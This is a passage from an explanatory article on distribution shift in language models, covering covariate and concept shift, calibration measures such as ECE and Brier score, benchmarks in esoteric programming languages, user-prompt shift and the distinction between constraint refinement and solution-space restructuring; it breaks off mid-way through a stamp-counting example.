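# Distribution shift and solution-space restructuring in language models: why performance falls sharply and confidence may not

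## Kinds of shift, and how performance and confidence are measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given in use or testing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do worse on tasks that their training text covers thinly or not at all. People who rely on their answers need to know how far accuracy falls on such tasks and whether the models' confidence falls with it. If confidence stays high, users may get no warning that the answers are less reliable.

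Models can fail on a familiar riddle when a small change removes its trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on thirty such pairs, each made up of a popular riddle and an altered version without the trick. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on the altered versions, the model answered as if the trick were still there. All nine models ran with extended reasoning switched off, but longer reasoning does not always prevent this kind of error. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives the example of Fibonacci's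 rabbit puzzle with a pair of rabbits that the prompt describes as permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning concluded that the population stays constant. A reasoning model treated the condition as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and went back to Fibonacci growth.

The wrong answers in such cases sound as sure as the right ones, but tone is weak evidence of a model's confidence. Fascendini and colleagues asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation, so the prompt itself called for an assured tone. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) write that models "confidently reproduce memorized solutions" to edited puzzles, but they scored the answers and reasoning steps, not confidence. Researchers have to measure confidence numerically to find out whether it changes when accuracy does.

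### Covariate shift and concept shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for an output. The data a model learns from follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each input occurs. $P(y \mid x)$, read "the probability of $y$ given $x$", is how likely each output is to be the correct one for that input, and it is what training tries to approximate. Distribution shift means that $P(x, y)$ differs between training and test. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, notes that this definition is too broad to be very useful, because swapping "yes" and "no" throughout a classification task would count as a shift even though the two tasks are opposites. It helps to ask which factor changed, $P(x)$ or $P(y \mid x)$.

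Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Michel gives the example of a translation system trained mostly on news articles that people then use on social media comments. The sentences are of a different kind, but what counts as a correct translation of each one has not changed. Under concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of generalisation tests, gives the example of "It doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. The correct answer can also change over time. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) imagine asking a model trained before 2023 which team Lionel Messi plays for. It may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami.

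The taxonomy calls concept shift "label shift", while Michel and Yang and colleagues use that term only for a change in how common each output is, as when an illness spreads but its symptoms stay the same.

A language model receives instructions and questions as one text, so a change that looks like concept shift can formally be covariate shift. Suppose a prompt stipulates that "+" means subtraction and then asks "What is 7 + 5?" The correct answer is now 2. The input is the rule together with the question, and the correct answer to that whole text was always 2. Only $P(x)$ has changed, since such prompts are rare. It would be concept shift if the input were the question alone, because the correct answer to the same input would have changed. With the rule included, it is covariate shift, even though the rule contradicts almost everything the training text contained about the plus sign.

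Concept shift occurs when a question stays the same but its correct answer changes. For example, if a shop cuts its refund period from thirty days to fourteen after a model's training has ended, and no one puts this in the prompt, the old answer to customers' questions about refunds is wrong.

A line of algebra shows why writing the rule down makes the difference. Let $c$ stand for whatever context settles the answer:

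$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x)$$

If "it doesn't run" is always negative in software reviews and always positive in mascara reviews, and nine in ten reviews containing the phrase are about software, the probability that it is negative is 0.9. If the mix reverses, the probability drops to 0.1, which is concept shift for a model given only the phrase. If the input also names the product, the correct label for each input is fixed, and only the frequency of each input changes. The taxonomy describes marking the domain or task in the input as a common remedy, which turns concept shift into covariate shift, or into no shift at all if the training data already contained inputs marked that way. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) covers the remaining shifts, which are in variables that a model cannot recover from the text, and argues that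 established methods for coping with shift do not address them.

The distinction affects how to interpret a failure. A model that ignores a rule in its prompt had all the information it needed, while a model that misses an undisclosed change lacked information it could get only from feedback or a search for newer information. The taxonomy calls covariate shift the easiest kind to tackle without further training, but a model may still find a strange rule hard to follow. The formal terms are also coarse. Covariate shift includes the cowboy who leaves on Monday, a prompt in an unfamiliar dialect, and solution-space restructuring, which is a change to how the parts of a problem depend on one another. The equations treat all of these alike, but models may handle them differently.

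### Judging what is out-of-distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) describes inputs or tasks that are rare in the training data or absent from it. Strictly, applying the term requires inspecting that data, which developers of the leading models mostly do not disclose. The taxonomy uses "assumed shift" for cases where researchers assume that training and test data differ without checking. Its examples include BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that researchers have run on models whose training sets are not public.

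In practice, researchers use proxies for how unfamiliar a task is to a model. One is scarcity. If little public text exists in a programming language, a model probably saw little of it, but it may still have seen some, and the language may share most of its rules with a popular one. Another is recency. Problems published after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data, but they may closely resemble older problems that were. A third is invented rules, such as those of a made-up game, which give the experimenter the most control but make the test somewhat less realistic.

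Edited versions of famous problems are perhaps the most popular stand-in, but they have two limitations. First, later models can learn published edits from the web, so an edit that was novel to one generation of models may be familiar to the next. Second, the edits may be selected because models fail on them. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), puzzle writers were instructed to make a minimal edit that renders a well-known puzzle trivial, check that large models still give the old solution, and edit again if they do not. A collection built this way shows that such failures exist and that people can find them, but it doesn't show how often an edit chosen without looking at the models' answers would produce one.

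Researchers without access to a model's training data can still test whether the model is familiar with an original riddle. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, which is hard to explain except by exposure in training. When a model had memorized a riddle, its odds of answering it correctly were 1.43 times as high as when it had not, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 0.76 times as high. This is about as direct as outside evidence gets, and it establishes that many of the originals were in the training data. The absence of the altered versions is still an assumption, though a reasonable one.

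### How large a drop is, and what caused it

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and a fall in accuracy is commonly reported either in percentage points or as a relative drop. If $A_0$ is accuracy before a change and $A_1$ is accuracy after it, the drop in percentage points is $A_0 - A_1$ and the relative drop is $(A_0 - A_1)/A_0$. On the riddles, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 50.7%, a drop of 34.2 points, or 40% in relative terms. The error rate more than tripled, from 15.1% to 49.3%. These figures all describe the same result, so a writer can make the fall look larger or smaller by choosing which one to report.

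The baseline used to calculate a relative drop matters most for weak models. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports a change of −35.68% relative to the baseline for the small model Gemma-2-2B under random changes to the wording of prompts. That would be a loss of 32 points from a baseline of 90%, but only 14 points from a baseline of 40%. Relative drops can also understate the loss when a model can guess. On questions with four options, a model that can no longer do the task at all still scores about 25%, so a fall from 90% to 25% is a total loss of performance but a relative drop of only 72%.

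Accuracy can fall without a shift, for example when problems of a familiar kind get longer and leave more room for mistakes. To attribute a fall to the shift, researchers need shifted problems that are as hard as the originals or, better, easier. The riddle pairs come close to this. Each twin keeps the topic, phrasing and approximate length of its original, and Fascendini and colleagues also gave the pairs to 100 people, who got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the twins right. Removing the trick made the problems easier for people and harder for the models, so difficulty in the ordinary sense cannot explain the models' lower accuracy. The human score on the genuine riddles is low partly because the researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. They applied no such exclusion to the models, whose knowledge of the originals was part of what they were studying.

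### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least three measurements, which need not agree.

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, when asked, that its answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prints a full prompt that shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, then has it choose, without any reasoning, among ten phrases from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The models in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ratings from 1 to 6, and those in *Geometric Parrots* (2026) filled in a field labelled CONFIDENCE. Stated confidence is available for any model that can follow the request, but it is text produced by the same process as the answer, and nothing forces it to reflect the chance of an error.

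Token probability comes from inside the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each as it goes. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) has the model write "The correct answer: X" and computes

$$\text{Conf} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w \in S}\log p(w \mid \text{preceding tokens})\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens in that phrase. This is the geometric mean of their probabilities, and the choice of tokens affects the result considerably. Suppose the model gives X itself a probability of 0.5 and each of the four fixed tokens before it a probability close to 1. The formula returns $0.5^{1/5}$, or about 0.87. A figure that measured the answer alone would be 0.5. Yang and colleagues add that many models behind a commercial interface do not expose these probabilities at all, and that the numbers reflect how plausible a piece of text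 is given the training data, which may have little to do with whether it is correct.

Sample agreement is the share of repeated answers to one question that match. If eight of a model's ten answers match, agreement is 0.8. The method needs some randomness in the output, so repetition would add almost no information at the deterministic setting that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues estimate that methods that generate several answers add 2 to 20 times the computation of an ordinary query, or more. They also observe that the idea behind these methods doesn't hold for requests such as "Tell me a joke", where varied answers are desirable. Agreement can also mislead on edited problems, since a model that recalls the old solution may give it every time.

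### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of answer $i$ among $N$ answers, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bluntest measure is overconfidence, mean confidence minus accuracy, when that is positive:

$$\text{Overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i$$

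Errors in opposite directions cancel here. A model that is too sure on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones may come out at zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into groups $B_s$ of similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each, weighted by the number of answers in the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

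It follows that ECE is never smaller than overconfidence computed from the same answers, and that the two are equal when every group errs in the direction of too much confidence. ECE has a known flaw of its own, which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, spell out. A model that attaches its average accuracy to every answer is perfectly calibrated and tells the user nothing about which answers to trust. The Brier score, which is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, is harder to satisfy:

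$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Ovadia and colleagues use a version that covers every label a classifier could choose. Open-ended answers have no such list, so the score uses only the model's probability that its answer is right. The score splits into a term for calibration, a term for how well confidence separates likely successes from likely failures, and a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are. Because of that last term, Brier scores from two tests with very different accuracy are hard to compare.

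Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* uses the psychology term for this measure, type 2 AUC.

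A worked example keeps these apart. A model gives 100 answers with a mean confidence of 90%, and 90 of them are right. Then the task changes, and on 100 new questions mean confidence is 88% while only 50 answers are right. Overconfidence has gone from 0 to 38 points. Suppose the model only ever uses two levels of confidence, 93.5% and 78.3%, and the answers fall out like this:

| Confidence | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after |
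|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.5% | 72 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| 78.3% | 18 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Before the change, each confidence level matches the accuracy of its answers, so ECE is zero. Afterwards ECE is 0.38, and the Brier score has risen from 0.09 to 0.38. Discrimination is unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.65 both times, because 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones still have the higher confidence level. Confidence therefore still helps rank the answers, but it now greatly overstates their accuracy. Answers given with 93.5% confidence are right 94% of the time before the change and 62% of the time after it.

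The example also shows why mean confidence dips by two points. The model assigns its two confidence levels to right and wrong answers in the same proportions as before. But more of its answers are now wrong, and wrong answers get the lower level more often, so the mean falls. A small dip is therefore poor evidence that a model has detected the change in the task.

### Calibration under shift before large language models

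Ovadia and colleagues ran an early large test of calibration under shift. They trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and ad-click records, then shifted the test data progressively further from the training data. They distorted two standard image collections in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They trained the text classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on ten others. In the ad data, they randomly replaced a growing share of the category labels. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, for every method of estimating uncertainty they used.

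Models that were well calibrated on familiar data were not always well calibrated on shifted data. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out examples, showed this most clearly. It worked well on ordinary test data and under slight shift, but became less effective as the shift increased. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks was the most robust method on most tests, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

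These classifiers were far smaller than current language models; the text classifier was a recurrent network with 32 units. They chose from a fixed list of labels and did not write statements of confidence. The image distortions were also the simplest kind of covariate shift, because blurring a picture of a ship doesn't change its correct label, and the method that recognized the sharp picture is still the right one to use. In the cowboy's case, however, the edit makes the familiar method cause the error.

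## Unfamiliar programming languages, users and subject areas

A model that can solve a problem can still fail when it has to give the solution in a form that was rare in its training data. Programming languages are convenient for studying this kind of covariate shift because a researcher can keep the problem fixed, change only the language, and run the resulting program to see whether it works. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) did this with esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and almost nobody uses for real work.

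### The same 80 problems in Python and five rare languages

The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of 20. For example, an Easy problem is to add two integers, a Medium one is to compute a factorial, a Hard one is to check whether parentheses balance, and an Extra-Hard one is to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Each problem has six tests, and a program counts as correct only if its output exactly matches the expected output on all six.

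The five languages have little in common with Python or with each other. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, most of which move along a row of memory cells or change the number in a cell. Befunge-98 arranges its commands on a grid, and execution can move across it in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays. All five can in principle express any computation that Python can.

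Sharma and Chopra estimated how rare each language is in training data by counting the repositories tagged with it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In May 2026 there were 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. Python therefore had about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. These counts are a rough guide to the contents of a model's training data, because tagging is optional and repositories vary in size.

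The models were GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, o4-mini-high, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting them:

- Zero-shot prompts contained the language's documentation and the problem.
- Few-shot prompts added three solved examples.
- In self-scaffolding, the model could revise its program up to five times after seeing the results of running it.
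- Textual self-scaffolding added a second call to a model, which criticised the program in words.
- The ReAct method split the work among a planner, a coder and a critic.

GPT-5.4 had the highest score in any language, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with self-scaffolding. No model solved any problem above the Easy tier, and none solved anything in Whitespace. Solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Extra attempts also helped little. With eight tries at each Befunge-98 problem, GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of them at least once, compared with 5.0% with a single try.

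The best score is, if anything, too high, because the feedback in self-scaffolding included the inputs and expected outputs of the same six tests used for grading.

Sharma and Chopra also ran the problems in Python and JavaScript. Each of the four models they give a breakdown for solved at least 79 of the 80 problems in both languages. These results are a better baseline than the 85 to 95% that leading models score on standard coding benchmarks, because those benchmarks use different problems.

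Sharma and Chopra's project website for *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gives the best model's overall accuracy as 3.8%. This is presumably an average across all five languages, whereas 11.2% is the best result in a single language. The website does not show the calculation, and it predates the revised version of the paper, in which GPT-5.4 with self-scaffolding solved 17 of the 400 combinations of problem and language, or 4.25%.

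### How much of the gap is unfamiliarity

A small program shows what the change of language involves. This Python code reads two digits typed side by side and prints their sum:

```python
s = input()
print(int(s[0]) + int(s[1]))
```

This Brainfuck program does the same, as long as the sum is below ten:

```
,>,[-<+>]++++++[-<-------->]<.
```

Suppose the input is 34. The first comma reads "3" and stores its character code, 51. The program then stores 52, the code for "4", in the next cell to the right. The loop `[-<+>]` subtracts one from the second cell and adds one to the first until the second is zero, which leaves 103 in the first. Character codes for digits are 48 higher than the digits, so the next loop subtracts eight six times. That leaves 55, the code for "7", and the full stop prints it. If the input is 55, the Python program prints 10 and the Brainfuck program prints a colon,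 character code 58.

The benchmark's own addition problem is much harder than this. Its tests include negative numbers and a sum of 1000, but a Brainfuck cell can hold only numbers from 0 to 255. A correct program has to read signs, store each number in pieces, carry between them and convert the result back into characters. Even someone who knew Brainfuck well would find that laborious. Part of the 89-point gap therefore comes from the difficulty of writing such programs. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge this, and consider the languages' deliberately awkward design a more important cause than the lack of training data. One of them solved most of the problems using the documentation that the models received, but could test each attempt in an interpreter. The paper has no scores for other people.

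Syntax errors account for another part of the failures. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100% of GPT-5.4's zero-shot programs had syntax errors and did not run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15 to 20% failed this way, and more ran but gave the wrong output. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to how much of each language the model has seen, arguing that with very little exposure it cannot write valid code, and with somewhat more it writes valid code that does the wrong thing.

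The repository counts fit this explanation poorly. Befunge-98 had fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace (86 versus 125), yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. The website's older breakdown of errors is also quite different, with 93.4% of Befunge-98 errors and 59.2% of Shakespeare errors classed as runtime errors.

Tokenization does not explain the zeros in Whitespace. A model could not write a valid program if its vocabulary merged or dropped runs of spaces and tabs, but Sharma and Chopra found that current vocabularies have separate tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks, and can reproduce a working program exactly. Even when told to output only those three characters, the models added visible formatting marks and introductions in English.

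The few-shot results suggest that these failures had little to do with programming skill. According to the paper's appendix, the three solved examples in each prompt were benchmark problems. A model that just copied them would have solved 3 of the 80, yet all five models scored zero in Whitespace. Either the models had trouble writing invisible text, or something went wrong in handling the prompts or replies.

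Examples appear to help more when an unfamiliar language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python. This supports the idea that models draw on what they already know, but it does not separate scarcity of training data from difficulty, because Pyth is closer to Python in both respects. Sharma and Chopra say that a causal claim would need a controlled experiment, such as training models on different amounts of an invented mini-language while keeping its syntax equally complex. Using newly invented rules alone would rule out earlier exposure, but the rules could still be hard for other reasons.

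### Agents that write the rare language from Python

Scores were very different once models could use a computer. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave the same problems to six coding agents, which are models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run its programs on its own inputs any number of times, and it had three submissions per problem. It never saw the inputs or expected outputs of the grading tests. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

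The table shows how many of the 80 problems GPT-5.4 xhigh solved in each study.

| Language | Tagged GitHub repositories | Best prompting method | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 80 | not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 | 79 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 80 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 | 80 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1 | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 | 80 |

The other five agents averaged lower scores over the four languages: 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, 24.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11.3% for Kimi K2.5. All six agents are within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from widely used Python projects. Tools therefore removed nearly all of the gap for the strongest agent but very little of it for the weakest.

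In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. This technique is called metaprogramming, and their instructions did not suggest it. On the addition problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed all six tests. A generator can name the memory cells and reuse one function wherever the program has to print a number. Someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to track every cell through thousands of symbols, and one misplaced symbol can break the code that follows.

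Sharma and colleagues then forbade generators. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems to 29, a loss of 62.5 percentage points, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. The agents also lost access to the command line, so part of the drop may come from losing its other uses, such as running scripts to test their programs. A second comparison more directly supports the importance of writing generators in a familiar language, which did not have to be Python. When the agents had to use JavaScript, GPT-5.4 still solved 77 problems and Opus 4.6 solved 63. With Rust, they solved 79 and 55.

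Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems as an agent, compared with 5 in the earlier study. The studies differed in too many ways to identify the cause. The agents had more opportunities to correct mistakes, could reuse earlier work, and had a new reference card for each language. The earlier material may also have contained errors. Sharma and Chopra printed a sample Shakespeare program containing the line "You are 72.", which is invalid according to the new card.

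A further experiment tested whether weaker agents lacked the idea of using a generator or the ability to build one. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them either written advice based on Opus 4.6's approach or the same advice with a library of working helper code. The library contained functions for jobs such as allocating memory cells and printing decimal numbers, but no solutions to benchmark problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80:

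| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and code library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The advice made almost no difference. The library brought Sonnet 4.6 level with Opus 4.6, so Sonnet could evidently plan solutions once it had working parts. The library also spared the agents some of the hardest work in Brainfuck, which is another sign that much of the original gap was due to difficulty. Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with the library, and more interpreter runs did not help it.

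These results undermine the strongest interpretation of the first study, the project website's claim that the low scores are a sign of "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Python, and as an agent it solved 319 of 320 in four languages that it had barely managed before. It could devise the algorithms and learn enough about each language to write working programs. It could not reliably write a long program in an awkward, unfamiliar notation without tools, which is a much narrower weakness than an inability to reason.

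As an agent, GPT-5.4 succeeded in Brainfuck by turning most of the work into Python, not by becoming as fluent in Brainfuck as it is in Python, and it did far worse when it could not do this. The approach depends on having an interpreter that shows whether the result works. A company's private programming language may come with one, but a question about the law of a small country does not. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the languages are rare in public code, not that the tasks were strictly out-of-distribution.

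### Changes of subject, user and region

Shifts outside programming are harder to isolate because question difficulty usually changes with the topic. In X-RAY, a reasoning test, mathematical training carried over only partly to other subjects. The passages that questions refer to can also change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which reading comprehension declined by up to 70% as passages changed from the versions in the training data.

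Seegmiller and Preum studied shifts that arise in ordinary use, when people begin to ask for different things or new people start using a model. They took the English conversations from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, and divided them by date, user type and region. They defined user types by how early a person first appeared in the data and how often that person sent prompts. The nine regions included California, Moscow and Tokyo.

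They further trained three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B, on prompts from one period, user group or region, together with the replies that OpenAI's models had given. Using 27 such training sets with each base model produced 81 trained models. Each then answered prompts from a later period, another user group or another region. GPT-4o judged whether its reply was better than that of an "oracle", a copy of the same base model trained on prompts from the test setting. The comparison covered 192 pairings of training and test data, with 100 test prompts in each.

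The paper's headline figure is a "73% average loss". This is easy to misread as a fall in accuracy, but it is the share of these head-to-head comparisons that the mismatched model lost. A reply can lose narrowly and still be perfectly useful, so the figure does not show how much worse the replies were. The average also combines very different results:

| Test prompts from | Similarity to training prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
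|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Another region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity scores use MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and gives a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for more similar collections. Random samples from the whole dataset scored 0.96 against each other.

For later prompts, the mismatched models lost only slightly more often than they won. The oracle's training data in that comparison also covered the earlier months, so the two models were trained on much the same data. But the mismatched models' losses tended to grow with the time between the training and test prompts.

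The result for user groups is harder to explain. Their prompts were the most similar to the training prompts, yet the mismatched models lost nearly as often as they did across regions. A model's owner therefore could not rely on this similarity score alone to predict how much a new group of users would affect the model. One possible reason for the result is that the oracle trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of the prompts and noticed that frequent users often sent variations on the same template. They kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but that would not exclude variations. Any advantage the oracle gained from them would not carry over to new users of the same type.

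The regional comparison may partly reflect language. One sample prompt from Paris is in French, even though the dataset was supposed to be limited to English.

The study is most relevant to organisations that train a small model on requests from their existing users and then offer it to other people. All three base models date from 2024, and Seegmiller and Preum trained each copy for only one pass through 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Models trained this way may adapt closely to the kinds of request in their training data. The results provide little evidence about large general-purpose models, whose developers train them on requests from a much wider range of people.

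## Constraint refinement and solution-space restructuring

*EsoLang-Bench* kept the problems the same and changed the language of the answer. A problem can also change while its language and subject stay the same, and some of these changes may be much harder for models than others. *X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. Constraint refinement adds or tightens a condition, which rules out some existing solutions but keeps the structure of the problem. Solution-space restructuring changes how the parts of the problem depend on one another, so the set of solutions takes a different form. Gao and colleagues claim that models are fairly robust to refinement but get sharply worse under restructuring.

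Suppose a school has to fit its lessons into a week. A new rule that no lesson may start before nine is a refinement, because it removes some timetables and every timetable that remains was acceptable before. If the school instead lets pupils choose their subjects, it restructures the problem. It now also has to decide which pupils go in which class, and those decisions affect when each class can meet. The old timetables don't solve this problem because they don't assign pupils to classes.

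In symbols, let $S$ be the set of solutions and $\varphi$ the added condition. Refinement gives

$$S' = \{s \in S : s \text{ satisfies } \varphi\} \subseteq S$$

After a constraint refinement, anyone who can list $S$ only has to check each entry against $\varphi$. This method can fail after restructuring, because a new solution may not even be the same kind of object as an old one. If the claim about models is right, people could predict which changes to a task are likely to cause failures without trying them all.

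### How X-RAY makes its test items

X-RAY starts from existing questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A language model translates each question into code for a solver, a program that finds values that satisfy a list of conditions or shows that none exist. Gao and colleagues then check the code for errors, compare its results on random inputs with known answers or a second solver's results, and have another language model judge whether the code matches the meaning of the question. Pass rates ranged from 81.5% to 97.6% across checks and subjects.

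Once a question is in code, software can change it in a controlled way. Gao and colleagues describe its structure with four numbers:

- Width ($c$) is how many constraints must hold at the same time.
- Depth ($d$) is how much nesting and branching there is.
- Coupling ($\kappa$) is how strongly shared variables, or quantities computed from them, tie the constraints together.
- Dependency length ($\ell$) is the smallest number of linked steps that leads to the answer.

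For example, a question about a number above 10 and below 20 has two constraints. Requiring the number to be even adds a third, which increases width. A rule that the number must be below 15 if it is even adds a branch, which increases depth.

Refinement operators add a constraint, tighten one, or narrow the range of a variable, and they mainly increase width. Restructuring operators put a constraint inside a condition or a loop, link variables through a shared computed quantity, add intermediate unknowns, or replace a direct statement with one that takes several steps to derive. These operators increase depth, coupling or dependency length.

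A solver computes the answer to each new version. A version is supposed to enter the test only if a solution exists and the answer is unique. Gao and colleagues then give models many versions with different random numbers and compare the models' answers with the solver's.

### Refinement: numbers with prime digits

The example of refinement starts with a counting question. A number is "3-primable" if it is divisible by 3 and all its digits are prime (2, 3, 5 or 7). How many numbers below 1000 are 3-primable?

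One such number has a single digit, 3, and five have two digits: 27, 33, 57, 72 and 75. A three-digit number is divisible by 3 only if its digits all leave the same remainder after division by 3 or all leave different ones. The digit 3 leaves 0, 7 leaves 1, and both 2 and 5 leave 2. Ten numbers have digits that all leave the same remainder: 333, 777 and the eight made from 2s and 5s. Twelve have digits that all leave different remainders, since a 3, a 7 and either a 2 or a 5 can appear in any order. The total is 28.

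Gao and colleagues first require the sum of the digits to be prime, and then also require that the digits not decrease from left to right. The first condition makes the question much easier for anyone who notices a shortcut. A number divisible by 3 has a digit sum divisible by 3, and the only prime divisible by 3 is 3, so the digits must sum to 3. With these digits, only the number 3 has that sum, so the answer falls from 28 to 1 and the solver doesn't have to list the candidates. The second condition doesn't change the answer, because a single digit is always in order.

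With other divisors, the conditions eliminate candidates more gradually. Twelve such numbers are divisible by 7: 7, 35, 77, 252, 273, 322, 357, 525, 532, 553, 735 and 777. Only 7, 322 and 553 have a prime digit sum, and of these only 7 has its digits in order.

| Conditions | Count for divisor 3 | Count for divisor 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime digits, divisible | 28 | 12 |
| Digit sum also prime | 1 | 3 |
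| Digits also in order | 1 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on versions with different upper limits and divisors. The reasoning model o4-mini had a high success rate throughout. GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, did acceptably when there were few numbers to consider, but its results became erratic as the range grew. Adding a second extra condition did not consistently make its results worse. Gao and colleagues think GPT-4o struggled mainly to search the range, and that filtering the results added little difficulty.

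X-RAY's definitions support classifying this example as either refinement or restructuring. The digit sum is computed from all the digits, and X-RAY lists shared computed quantities among its restructuring operators. But divisibility already links the digits, so the new condition doesn't link variables that were previously independent, which fits refinement.

### Restructuring: amounts made with stamps

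A postage problem illustrates restructuring. Someone must have exactly 20 stamps, each worth 1 or 5 cents, and be able to make every whole amount from 1 to 100 cents from them. The task is to find the smallest number of 5-cent stamps that meets these conditions.

It is easiest to solve the general version, with $N$ stamps worth 1 or $y$ cents and amounts up to $x$, where $x$ is larger than $N$. If $k$ of the stamps are worth $y$, the other $N-k$ are worth 1, and all of them together are worth $N + k(y-1)$. That total has to reach $x$. There must also be at least $y-1$ ones to make the amounts between multiples of $y$. The smallest possible number of $y$-cent stamps is therefore

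$$k = \left\lceil \frac{x-N}{y-1} \right\rceil, \quad \text{provided that } N-k \ge y-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

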